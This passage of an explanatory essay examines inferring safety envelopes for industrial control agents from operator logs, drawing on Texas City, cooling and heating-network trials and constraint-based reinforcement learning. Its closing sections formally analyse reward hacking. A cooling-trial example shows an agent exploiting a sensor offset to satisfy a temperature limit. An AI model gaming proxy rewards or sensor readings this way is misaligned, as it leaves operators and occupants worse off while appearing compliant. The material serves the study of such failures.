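The assumed reward may be wrong. In the earlier example, it was 3, 2 and 1 for shifts at 62, 68 and 74 °C, and forbidding 62 °C multiplied the likelihood of ten shifts at 68 °C by about 57,000. Suppose the analyst overlooked that cooler liquid makes the next stage work harder, which lowers the reward at 62 °C by 3 per shift. The true rewards are then 0, 2 and 1, and forbidding 62 °C multiplies the likelihood by only 2.6. The operators avoided 62 °C because its reward was low, but the analyst inferred a ban. If the plant later replaces the next stage with one that handles cool liquid easily,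 the inferred ban will still rule out 62 °C, even though the operators' reason for avoiding it is gone.

Assuming the wrong reward can also cause a real limit to be missed. Suppose hotter liquid is valuable enough that a shift at 74 °C has a true reward of 4, but the operators stay at 68 °C because they know the lining is weak. With the correct reward, forbidding 74 °C multiplies the likelihood of their behaviour by 57,000. With the assumed reward of 1, the factor is only 2.6, and a cautious stopping rule might leave the limit out.

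Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and show that the two ideas are hard to tell apart even in the mathematics. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Constraint inference was supposed to be a different problem, which recent work writes as

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[\, J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \,\big]$$

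Here $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy, $r$ is the known reward, $c$ is the unknown cost, $\lambda$ is its weight, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. The goal is to find a weighted cost under which the experts outperform every other policy by as much as possible. If the candidate costs include every positive multiple of each candidate, then $\lambda c is itself a candidate, so there is no need to search for $\lambda$ separately, and the problem becomes a search for a correction to the reward.

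Hugessen and colleagues compared the approaches on five simulated robot tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Most of the hidden limits in these tasks restrict the robot's position. With some adjustments to the training, their simpler method earned more reward before the first violation than the benchmark's maximum entropy method, and on most measures it broke the limits less often. The team did not claim that the simpler approach is always better, because results varied widely between runs and the two methods used different underlying learning algorithms.

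The distinction still matters when an engineer reuses the result. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the learned cost can serve as a constraint in a new task if the engineer chooses a new weight for it. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a learned correction to the reward may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment, where a transferred constraint does better. There are therefore good safety reasons to treat a learned cost as a ban, but the demonstrations aren't evidence for one, because the same cost fits them whether the operators regarded a state as forbidden or only as undesirable.

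### What people's arrangements reveal

Past behaviour is still useful evidence despite these ambiguities. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) make the best case for using it in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. Designers writing a reward easily forget preferences that the world already satisfies. But people who have been living or working somewhere have already arranged it largely as they want it, so a newly arrived robot can learn their preferences from the arrangement.

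Suppose a robot finds an unbroken vase on the shortest route across a room. If the residents didn't care about the vase, they would presumably have taken that route often and knocked it over. If an indifferent person would break it on half of all crossings, the chance of it surviving ten crossings is 1 in 1,024. Residents who valued the vase would almost certainly have walked round it. After ten crossings, an intact vase is therefore about a thousand times as likely if the residents care about it as if they don't, whereas after one crossing it is only twice as likely.

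The algorithm by Shah and colleagues generalises this reasoning. For each candidate reward $R$, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories $\tau$ that could have led to the state $s_0$ in which the robot starts:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid R)$$

Rewards that make the present state likely become more plausible. In small simulated environments, this identified side effects to avoid and some preferences about how things should be arranged. The calculation needs a model of how people choose, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. But it shows how much one can learn by making the ordinary assumption that people mostly act in their own interests.

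*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives another reason for caution about changing things. People ask for chores because they want a particular change to their house, but most possible changes are undesirable. The same is true of a working plant. Some of its arrangements may never have appeared in a specification, such as a second pump that somebody keeps warm in case the first fails.

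This argument supports the tank's lower limit well. The tank would cool to room temperature if left alone, so somebody has to pay for heat to keep it above 60 °C year after year. But if the heater would never have pushed the tank past 75 °C, staying below that limit took no effort and is little evidence that the operators cared about it. The evidence would be stronger if the log showed them repeatedly cutting the power or running cooling water as the tank approached 75 °C. An engineer can therefore rank inferred limits by how much the operators gave up to stay inside them.

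Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, presents the state of the world as an additional source of information, useful because human feedback is expensive. This is a more modest role than that of a safety envelope that replaces preferences altogether. The argument also depends on people having been able to notice and correct whatever they disliked, and a shrinking safety margin may be harder to notice than a broken vase.

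### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how such margins shrink. He pictured everyday work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails economically; beyond the second, the work is more than people can bear; and beyond the third, it is no longer safe.

Within that space, people constantly vary how they do things, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so behaviour drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. Safety campaigns counter this drift only while they continue.

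People often can't see the third boundary approaching, partly because well-designed plants have several layers of protection. When someone bypasses one layer, the others still work and nothing happens. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on which other layers people elsewhere have bypassed. Investigators traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and schedules, made by people in different departments who could not see the combined effect. Rasmussen argued that once decisions like these have set up an accident, one ordinary mistake or another will eventually trigger it.

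Suppose the tank's night crew lets the temperature rise before the end of a shift so that the morning crew has less heating to do. In the first year it peaks at 70 °C. Nothing goes wrong, and the peak rises by one degree a year until it reaches 75 °C. An envelope based on the minimum and maximum readings would then have an upper limit of 75 °C. An engineer who used the same method five years earlier would have set the limit at 70 °C, although the tank and its hazards were the same.

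Rasmussen based his account largely on investigations of disasters, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These investigations show that drift can precede an accident, but not how often plants drift without having one or how many don't drift at all. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the behaviour he described. This shows that his account is coherent, but doesn't establish that real plants behave that way.

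As a remedy, he proposed identifying the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, making them visible to the people doing the work, and letting those people practise coping near the boundaries. He thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a wide margin that would erode under pressure. This supports the use of safety envelopes, provided their limits come from studying the hazard, because limits inferred from a log are based on the behaviour that he expected to drift.

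### Start-ups at Texas City

Hugessen and colleagues state that existing human-run control may be inefficient but is "safe" in the sense that people obey constraints reflecting their understanding of safety. The case for learning limits from operators depends on this premise, and records from one refinery provide a test of it.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up, feeding liquid in for three hours without taking any out. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, described the tower's history in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

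The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter measured only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. Under the written procedure, operators were to fill the tower to 50% on the transmitter, or about 6.5 feet. Investigators examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, the last of which ended in the accident.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Level rose above the transmitter's range | 15 of 19 start-ups |
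| Level stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 of 19 start-ups |
| Pressure exceeded its alarm setting | 14 of 19 start-ups |
| Level stayed within range and pressure within its alarm limits | 1 of 19 start-ups |
| High-level alarm, set at 72% | 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total |
| Low-level alarm, set at 35% | 9 times, for slightly more than 5 hours in total |

Nobody at the refinery investigated any of the 18 earlier start-ups or treated them as abnormal. Operators knew that letting the level fall too low could damage the furnace, so they kept it high. The Board concluded that the operators understood the risk of a low level but not of a high one.

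This record fits much of Rasmussen's account. Operators departed from the procedure to protect equipment and finish on time, nothing terrible followed, and the departure became normal practice. The record is weaker evidence for gradual drift, because the totals don't show whether levels rose from one start-up to the next.

An envelope fitted to these records would have allowed the practice. Minimum and maximum limits would extend to the top of the transmitter's scale, and above that point the agent could not distinguish a level of 10 feet from one of 150. Percentile limits would do little better if the engineer fitted them to start-ups alone. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours, so the 99th percentile would fall below the alarm setting only if the 19 start-ups lasted more than 5,000 hours in total, or about 11 days each. Including five years of normal running could lower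 that percentile, since 50 hours is only about 0.1% of five years. The limit would then reflect how full the tower usually was, and would still not show when a high level becomes dangerous.

A more sophisticated method could make the same error. The tower spent about ten times as long in high alarm as in low alarm, and operators made some effort to avoid a low level. Constraint inference would probably find a firm lower limit and either a loose upper limit or no upper limit. That would accurately reflect what the operators believed. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the fault was in the planner, because the operators didn't want an explosion but didn't know that a high level could cause one. An observer with only the log could not distinguish them from people who knew the danger and accepted it.

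Even investigators with access to witnesses disagreed about how to interpret the operators' conduct. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* stressed that people had skipped steps in the procedure, that one operator had overfilled and overheated the tower without understanding the consequences, and that others had relied on "local practices" to control the pressure. It also faulted supervisors for not checking which procedure was in use. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board emphasised instead that these were established habits, which an outdated procedure and tolerant managers had encouraged.

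### Whose preferences a log holds

A control log records operators' actions. At Texas City, the operators wanted to protect the furnace and complete the start-up without delay, and the tower's levels reflect both aims.

The managers' preferences are harder to identify. They had issued a procedure that specified 50%, which suggests they wanted the level kept there. But they had also let operators mark steps as "not applicable" and carry on by other means. They had access to the computer records of earlier start-ups, yet engineers and supervisors told investigators they were unaware of the deviations. An engineer trying to infer management's preferences would have to decide whether to rely on the written procedure or on the departures from it that managers had tolerated.

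Regulators and legislators are further from the controls. Rasmussen described safety as a chain that runs from government through regulators and companies to the staff who operate the equipment, with each level interpreting the aims of the one above. Governments want safety, but also employment and trade. Many regulators set general duties, such as providing a workplace free from recognised hazards, and leave companies to work out the details. The operator log records the result as a series of valve positions, which also reflect everyone else's aims and pressure to save money.

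The log may not record any choices by the people most at risk. All 15 people who died at Texas City were contractors working in or near trailers beside the unit, and none of the contract workers in the area were essential to the start-up. The blast also shattered windows in homes and businesses up to three-quarters of a mile away. These contractors and residents never operated the tower, so its records contain no evidence of how much risk they would have accepted.

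## What a set of ranges cannot express

Suppose everyone with a stake in the tank, including contractors and neighbours, agreed that its temperature should stay between 60 and 75 °C. The limits would be right, but the envelope would still omit much of what they want.

### Preferences between permitted states

A box reward gives the tank the same score at 61 °C and 68 °C, even if every operator would choose 68 °C. Three operators could also rank 61, 68 and 74 °C in three different orders and still agree on the box.

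Narrowing the range to 67–69 °C would turn a preference for 68 °C into a ban on temperatures outside that range. A penalty that grows with distance from 68 °C would be less drastic, but someone has to decide how fast it grows. Operators might be willing to pay 5 euros a day in extra energy to run at 68 °C instead of 61 °C, or they might be willing to pay 500. The ranges for temperature and energy cost would be the same in both cases.

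People often find such exchange rates hard to state. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues trained an agent to run the cooling plants of two building complexes. Small violations of some limits were tolerable, so the team could have assigned each violation a penalty. They found it very hard to get anyone to specify the penalties, and used limits instead.

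### Variables that move together

More liquid needs more heat, so in the tank's log the heater power rises and falls with the flow. Let $x_1$ be the heater power and $x_2$ the flow, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of 0.9. An engineer sets limits of ±3 on each. The point (2, −2) is well within both limits, but it represents a lot of heat going into very little liquid, which the operators never allowed.

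The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, taking into account how the variables normally move together:

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average, which is zero for both variables, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and the correlation:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

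Multiplying this out gives

$$D^2(x) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}$$

At (2, −2) the squared distance is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. At (2, 2), where heater power and flow are both high, it is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2. The two points are equally far from the edges of the box.

The large number comes from the gap between heater power and flow. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so its standard deviation is about 0.45. At (2, −2) the gap is 4, or almost nine standard deviations. If the readings followed a normal distribution, about 12% of them would be at least as far out as (2, 2). A reading as far out as (2, −2) would occur less than once in the age of the universe, even at one reading a minute. Real logs have more extreme readings than a normal distribution predicts, but (2, −2) would still be very unusual.

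An engineer could therefore use an elliptical envelope that permits only points with $D^2$ up to 9.2, which under the same assumption includes 99% of readings. The ellipse has about 35% of the area of the box. The convex hull of Lindner and colleagues can also exclude combinations that nobody ran. With either shape, every state inside still counts as equally good. The Mahalanobis distance measures only how unusual a state is, which may have little to do with how bad it is.

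### Many variables at once

As variables are added, a box becomes too strict about some states and too loose about others. With percentile limits, for example, twenty independent variables that are each in range 99% of the time are all in range together only $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of the time. To raise that to 99%, each range would have to cover 99.95% of its variable's readings. For normally distributed variables, the limits would have to widen from ±2.58 to ±3.48 standard deviations, which multiplies the volume of the box by about 400.

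The looseness comes from the corners. Suppose people mind the total deviation, so that they would accept one variable being far from its ideal value, or several being slightly off, but not all of them being far off at once. If they accept any state where the squared deviations add up to at most 1, the acceptable states form a ball of radius 1. The smallest box around the ball has limits of ±1 on every variable. In ten dimensions the ball fills this share of the box:

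$$\frac{\pi^5 / 5!}{2^{10}} = \frac{2.55}{1024} \approx 0.25\%$$

People would accept 79% of the box defined by the ranges in two dimensions and 52% in three. At a corner of the ten-dimensional box, every variable is at its limit and the total squared deviation is 10, ten times what people would accept.

Shrinking the box to fit inside the ball would require limits of ±0.32, and the smaller box would contain only 0.4% of the acceptable states. An engineer who sets separate limits for ten variables must therefore either permit mostly unacceptable states or forbid nearly all the acceptable ones. These comparisons are by volume, which doesn't account for how often the plant visits each state. Human operators may never go near a corner of the original box, but an agent choosing its own settings has no habit of avoiding the corners.

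### Thermal comfort

A thermostat keeps a room's air within a temperature band, but the people in the room want to feel neither hot nor cold. The standard index of this feeling is the predicted mean vote, which the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger published around 1970. It estimates the average rating a large group of people would give, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), where 0 is neutral. Its six inputs are air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. A second formula converts the vote into the percentage of people who would be dissatisfied, which is never below 5%.

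Putting the same air temperature of 23.5 °C into the formulas with different values for the other inputs gives these results:

| Conditions at 23.5 °C | Predicted mean vote | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: summer clothes, desk work, surfaces at 25.5 °C, still air, 60% humidity | 0.0 | 5% |
| Humidity of 30% | −0.2 | 6% |
| Surfaces at 23.5 °C | −0.3 | 7% |
| Air moving at 0.3 metres per second | −0.6 | 11% |
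| Light standing work | +0.6 | 12% |
| A winter suit | +0.7 | 15% |

The usual target for buildings is a vote between −0.5 and +0.5. The last three cases fall outside that range, although the thermostat reading is the same in all six.

Luo and colleagues describe the goal of a building's cooling as keeping air temperature and humidity within a desired range. These are two of the six inputs to the predicted mean vote, an index of thermal comfort. Sensors could also measure two others, air speed and surface temperature. The remaining two, clothing and activity, vary between people in the same room, so no single range would suit everyone. The index doesn't solve that problem either, because it predicts a group's average rating of how warm or cold they feel.

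### Limits that depend on the operating mode

Each operating mode of a plant can be a separate regime, in which the plant's variables relate to one another in a particular way, and the right limits can differ between regimes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the ETA Research Factory, a test site at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has a buffer tank between the equipment that produces heat and the processes that use it.

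| Mode | Target supply temperature | Permitted range in the middle of the buffer tank |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 70 °C | 45 to 85 °C |
| Building | 55 °C | 40 to 85 °C |

A single temperature range does not suit both production and building mode. A range of 40 to 85 °C would let the agent drop the tank to 42 °C during production, which is too low. Raising the minimum to 45 °C would rule out 42 °C in building mode, where it is acceptable. The network needs a separate range for each mode and a reliable signal of which mode it is in.

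Some limits change continuously. In the cooling trials, the upper limit for one temperature came from a formula with six other quantities, some measured and some that the facility manager could change. Some cooling plants can also switch to "free cooling" in cold weather, using outside air instead of the chillers' compressors to cool the water. Different constraints then apply.

### Wear and switching

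A range applies to the state of a plant at one moment, but some harm depends on the order of events. Suppose one pump runs for twelve hours and then rests for twelve, while another alternates between one minute on and one minute off. Both run for half the day, but the first starts once and the second starts 720 times. Starts wear out motors, so the second pump will probably fail much sooner.

No reward that scores one state at a time can distinguish between these two days if "on" and "off" are the only states. Without discounting, the total reward is

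$$\sum_t r(s_t) = \sum_s N(s)\, r(s)$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of minutes spent in state $s$. Both pumps have the same counts and therefore the same total.

The usual solution is to add some of the history to the state. At Darmstadt, the agent receives the current runtime of each combined heat and power unit, a gas engine that produces both heat and electricity. The software doesn't let the agent switch a unit off until it has run for three hours. But an engineer can add only the history that someone already knows is important.

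A limit on switching also forces the agent to look further ahead. In the cooling trials, chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required predicting that the others would be enough for that long. Luo and colleagues wrote rules for this decision by hand instead of leaving it to the learned model. The chillers' running time also had to be balanced over several weeks, and the researchers did not let the agent control the order in which the chillers start and stop.

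### The Darmstadt heating network

The Darmstadt network has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. Every three minutes the agent chooses a setting for each of these four components. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the factory's existing rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range.

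Lademann and colleagues judge a controller by five measures, and the permitted range reflects little of what they cover:

- **Operating costs** include electricity, gas and maintenance, minus income from the electricity that the units generate.
- **Security of supply** is how far the top of the buffer tank falls below the target temperature. Being above the target doesn't count.
- **Energy efficiency** is useful heat and electricity divided by the energy that went in.
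- **System wear** is the average time a combined heat and power unit runs before stopping. The manufacturer requires at least three hours, and longer is better.
- **Carbon dioxide emissions** are counted per kilowatt-hour.

These aims conflict, and only some have a price. The reward adds monetary costs to penalties for temperature deviations, switching a unit on, running it too briefly, and ending a training run early. The team weighted only the penalties, using the rule-based controller as a reference for realistic weights. This gives the penalties a defensible scale, but it shares a weakness with limits inferred from logs. If the old controller allowed a certain shortfall in temperature, its designers may have thought the shortfall unimportant, or may not have known how to avoid it.

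The team trained the agent in a simulation that they had calibrated with measurements from the factory. Over a two-day check, its totals were within 6% of the real ones for electricity and 5% for gas. In a separate 24-hour test of a simulation of the same network, which Lademann, Clement and colleagues, in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, describe, the errors were 13.3% and 11.6%. The team then compared the agent with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three days of real operation:

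| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: agent | Real: rules | Real: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs (cents per kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average runtime (hours, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
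| Carbon dioxide (grams per kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation the agent was better on every measure except wear. Its costs were 18% lower, but average runtime fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4. Both figures satisfy the three-hour minimum, so the limit alone would not distinguish between them.

In the real factory, the agent outperformed the rule-based controller only on emissions. The largest change was in security of supply, where the agent's shortfall was more than three times the controller's. A shortfall of 3.5 °C matters to a process that needs heat at 70 °C, but the envelope allows the middle of the tank to fall to 25 °C below that target. The system could therefore run stably inside its envelope and still do its main job worse than before.

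The agent also ran the network in an unusual way that a range for the buffer temperature does not address. In both simulation and reality, it kept the storage tank constantly active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used the second combined heat and power unit. This kept temperatures stable but didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the lack of forecasts, the reward weights and the discounting of later rewards, and warn that operators may be reluctant to accept it because it is unfamiliar.

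Three days of operation at one test site are weak evidence of how well such agents perform in general, particularly since the two real runs began from different conditions. The comparison is more useful for showing how much two controllers can differ while staying within the same limits.

### The commercial cooling trials

Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, used more limits. Their agent controlled the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. The agent also had to satisfy 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperatures.

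Every five minutes, the agent evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the first group of constraints. Neural networks predicted the energy use and future measurements for each one. The agent discarded any combination predicted to break a limit on the measurements, allowing a margin for uncertainty, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and Trane's conventional controller in charge on alternate days. Adjusted for weather and demand, energy use was about 9% lower under the agent at one site and 13% lower at the other. Luo and colleagues report that occupants remained as comfortable as before. They base this on the agent keeping to the building managers' constraints about as well as the conventional controller did, which is evidence about comfort only to the extent that the constraints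 describe what occupants find comfortable.

The managers had never needed to write down such a list before. They could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but listing every constraint in advance was very hard, even with Trane's help. Some problems with the list became visible only once the agent was running. At times several constraints contradicted one another, so the agent found no permitted settings and handed control back to the conventional controller. At other times the conventional controller took actions that the constraints did not allow the agent to take.

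In both situations the team went back to Trane, and in the second they relaxed the constraints. The wishes that emerged during the trials were therefore mostly permissions. People had written limits stricter than they wanted, and they noticed only when they saw the consequences. Luo and colleagues don't describe the opposite case, in which the agent violates a requirement that people forgot to write down, but such a gap would also be harder to notice because the software would have no conflict to report.

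A limit can also miss its purpose because it applies to a sensor reading. One constraint kept the water in a shared pipe at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so the agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which the pipe's sensor measured as 45 °F. This was a legitimate saving if the pipe's sensor was accurate, but if the chillers' sensors were accurate instead, the water was warmer than the limit allowed.

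Later work on similar plants still depends on people to set priorities. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes an agent for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. Its designers wrote a reward that puts hard constraints first and then accounts for each chiller's efficiency at partial load.

### Specifying behaviour by constraints alone

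Some researchers think wishes are better expressed as constraints than as rewards. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) argues for this using video-game characters. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping enough energy 99% of the time. The team first tried to express these wishes as penalties, testing seven weights for each.

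| Number of wishes | Combinations tested | Combinations that met every wish and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Many |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

They then replaced the penalties with constraints on how often something happens. For a behaviour $k$, such as standing in lava, the constraint is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{behaviour } k \text{ occurs at step } i] \;\le\; \tilde d_k$$

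The threshold $\tilde d_k$ is a fraction of time, from 0 to 1, that a designer can choose directly. The algorithm learns the constraints' weights during training, as Sun and colleagues' algorithm did for the simulated reactor.

In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the agent could meet each of five such constraints separately while reaching its goal. When they imposed all five together, it met them all but stopped reaching the goal. They solved this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach the goal in 99% of attempts. The agent then met all six constraints, and a version with four behavioural constraints also worked in a much larger game world.

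Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the reward to zero. They trained Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs with wheels, to stand up from a random pose. None of the five hand-written rewards they tried in simulation got the robot fully upright. Two kinds of constraint were enough: the robot must not fall over, and at the final step every joint must be within a thousandth of a radian or metre of its target. They don't claim that every possible reward would have failed.

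Standing up safely required more constraints. The team added them one at a time and averaged ten runs for each version:

| Constraints | Fastest leg rotation (radians per second) | Final tilt (sideways, forwards) |
|---|---|---|
| Final pose and no falling | 3.0 | 3.9°, 5.7° |
| Also no contact between body and floor | 8.9 | 6.9°, 3.8° |
| Also leg rotation below 2 radians per second | 1.1 | 3.8°, 4.7° |
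| Also a level body at the end | 1.7 | 0.06°, 0.06° |

When the designers banned contact with the floor, the robot swung its legs almost three times as fast, which could have damaged it or hurt someone nearby. It stopped only when they added another constraint. With all five kinds of constraint in place, the trained policy made a real robot stand up from all 19 starting poses without further training.

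These results answer several of the objections to ranges well. A constraint on the final step depends on time, and a cap on how often something happens applies to the whole run. A very narrow range around a target can also express a preference for one state over all others. But a cap on frequency still ignores order, so the pump that switches every minute and the pump that runs for twelve hours would both satisfy "on for at most half the day".

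People also designed all of these constraints rather than taking them from a record of past operation. Roy and colleagues chose the five behaviours and the thresholds, and kept a reward for reaching the goal and moving towards it. Ishihara and colleagues chose the target pose, the speed limit and the tolerances, and trained the robot on easy starting poses before harder ones. Their success is therefore evidence that careful specification works, but little evidence about whether minimum and maximum values from an operator log would.

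Constraints also don't specify what the agent should do when it can't satisfy all of them. Roy and colleagues tested this by requiring a character never to touch the ground. The weight on that constraint kept growing until training collapsed. Limiting the weights kept training stable. But the algorithm adjusts the weights according to which constraints the agent is breaking, so they don't reflect which constraint people would rather give up.

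Ishihara and colleagues also note that constraints alone do not suit tasks that call for as much of something as possible, such as walking as fast as the robot can. They suggest combining constraints with a reward for such tasks. Saving energy in a building is a similar task, because further savings are worthwhile however little energy the building already uses.

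## How an agent exploits a box reward

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining on the proxy reward while losing on the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise by comparing pairs of policies. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

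$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

An agent that moves from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ scores better on the proxy in training but leaves people worse off. If the policy set $\Pi$ contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy in $\Pi$ with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

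Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose from all policies, the only unhackable proxy rewards are those that give every policy the same return and those that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. An agent can learn nothing from the first kind, and anyone who could write down the second kind wouldn't need a proxy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions but makes no assumptions about how actions change the state.

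A box reward fits neither description. It scores states inside the box above states outside, so it isn't constant, and it ties 61 °C with 68 °C, which the tank's operators would not do. It is therefore hackable. Suppose the true objective gives a run at 68 °C a value of 10, a run at 61 °C a value of 5 and a run at 50 °C a value of 0:

| Policy | True value per run | Box reward per run |
|---|---|---|
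| Always 68 °C | 10 | 1 |
| Always 61 °C | 5 | 1 |
| Always 50 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 68 °C in nine runs out of ten, 50 °C in the tenth | 9 | 0.9 |

An agent that switches from the mixed policy in the last row to a constant 61 °C raises its box reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true value from 9 to 5.

The general proof follows the same pattern for policies that can mix in this way. If two rewards are unhackable, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Every other policy matches some mixture of the best and worst on true value, and some mixture, possibly a different one, on proxy reward. Holding 61 °C matches a half-and-half mixture on true value but the best policy itself on box reward. Any mixture between those two has a higher true value than holding 61 °C but a lower box reward. Two rewards can avoid such reversals only if every policy matches the same mixture on both,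 and then they rank all policies identically.

An agent can exploit the box reward even if we consider only policies that score well on this proxy. If the mixed policy runs at 50 °C once in a hundred runs, its box reward is 0.99 and its true value is 9.9, and the agent still gains box reward by switching to 61 °C. Skalse and colleagues proved that the result holds for the set of all policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best.

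Limiting the agent to a short list of policies can help prevent exploitation. If the agent could only hold 50, 61 or 68 °C permanently, the box reward would tie two of the three and never reverse the true order. Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) made a small correction to that theorem, which fails if every policy on the list is a mixture of the same two policies. The true and proxy returns then vary linearly with the mixture's proportions, so the two rewards either agree on every comparison or disagree on every one.

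*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in simulation but lower in the real system. The paper proves that such a reversal is almost unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from. The Darmstadt heating network may be an example, since the learning agent outscored the rule-based controller in simulation but not in the real factory.

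Skalse and colleagues caution that an agent won't necessarily hack a hackable proxy. They also say their definition may be too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which a trained agent is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is lower than that of a chosen base policy. For the tank, the natural base policy is the one the operators already follow.

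In a plant with many variables, the agent could earn one point for each variable in range. Skalse and colleagues show the risk of equal points with a cleaning robot that earns 1 point for each room it cleans. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) than for cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), but the owner prefers the clean kitchen (3 versus 2.5). If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, the robot's reward would be unhackable. Equal points are therefore safe only if keeping more variables in range is never worse than keeping fewer.

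### Why the tank agent settles near the edge

Suppose the tank sits at 50 °C with the heater off, and that each degree above 50 °C costs 1 per hour in heating. Being outside the 60–75 °C box costs a penalty of $P$ per hour. The agent chooses a set-point $m$, and the temperature $T$ varies around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The expected cost per hour is

$$C(m) = (m - 50) + P \cdot \Pr(T < 60 \text{ or } T > 75)$$

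Near the lower limit the chance of exceeding 75 °C is negligible, so the probability is $\Phi(60 - m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lowering the set-point by a small amount saves heating at a rate of 1 per degree and adds penalties at a rate of $P\,\varphi(m - 60)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The cheapest set-point near the box is where these two rates are equal:

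$$\varphi(m - 60) = \frac{1}{P} \quad \Rightarrow \quad m = 60 + \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{P}{\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

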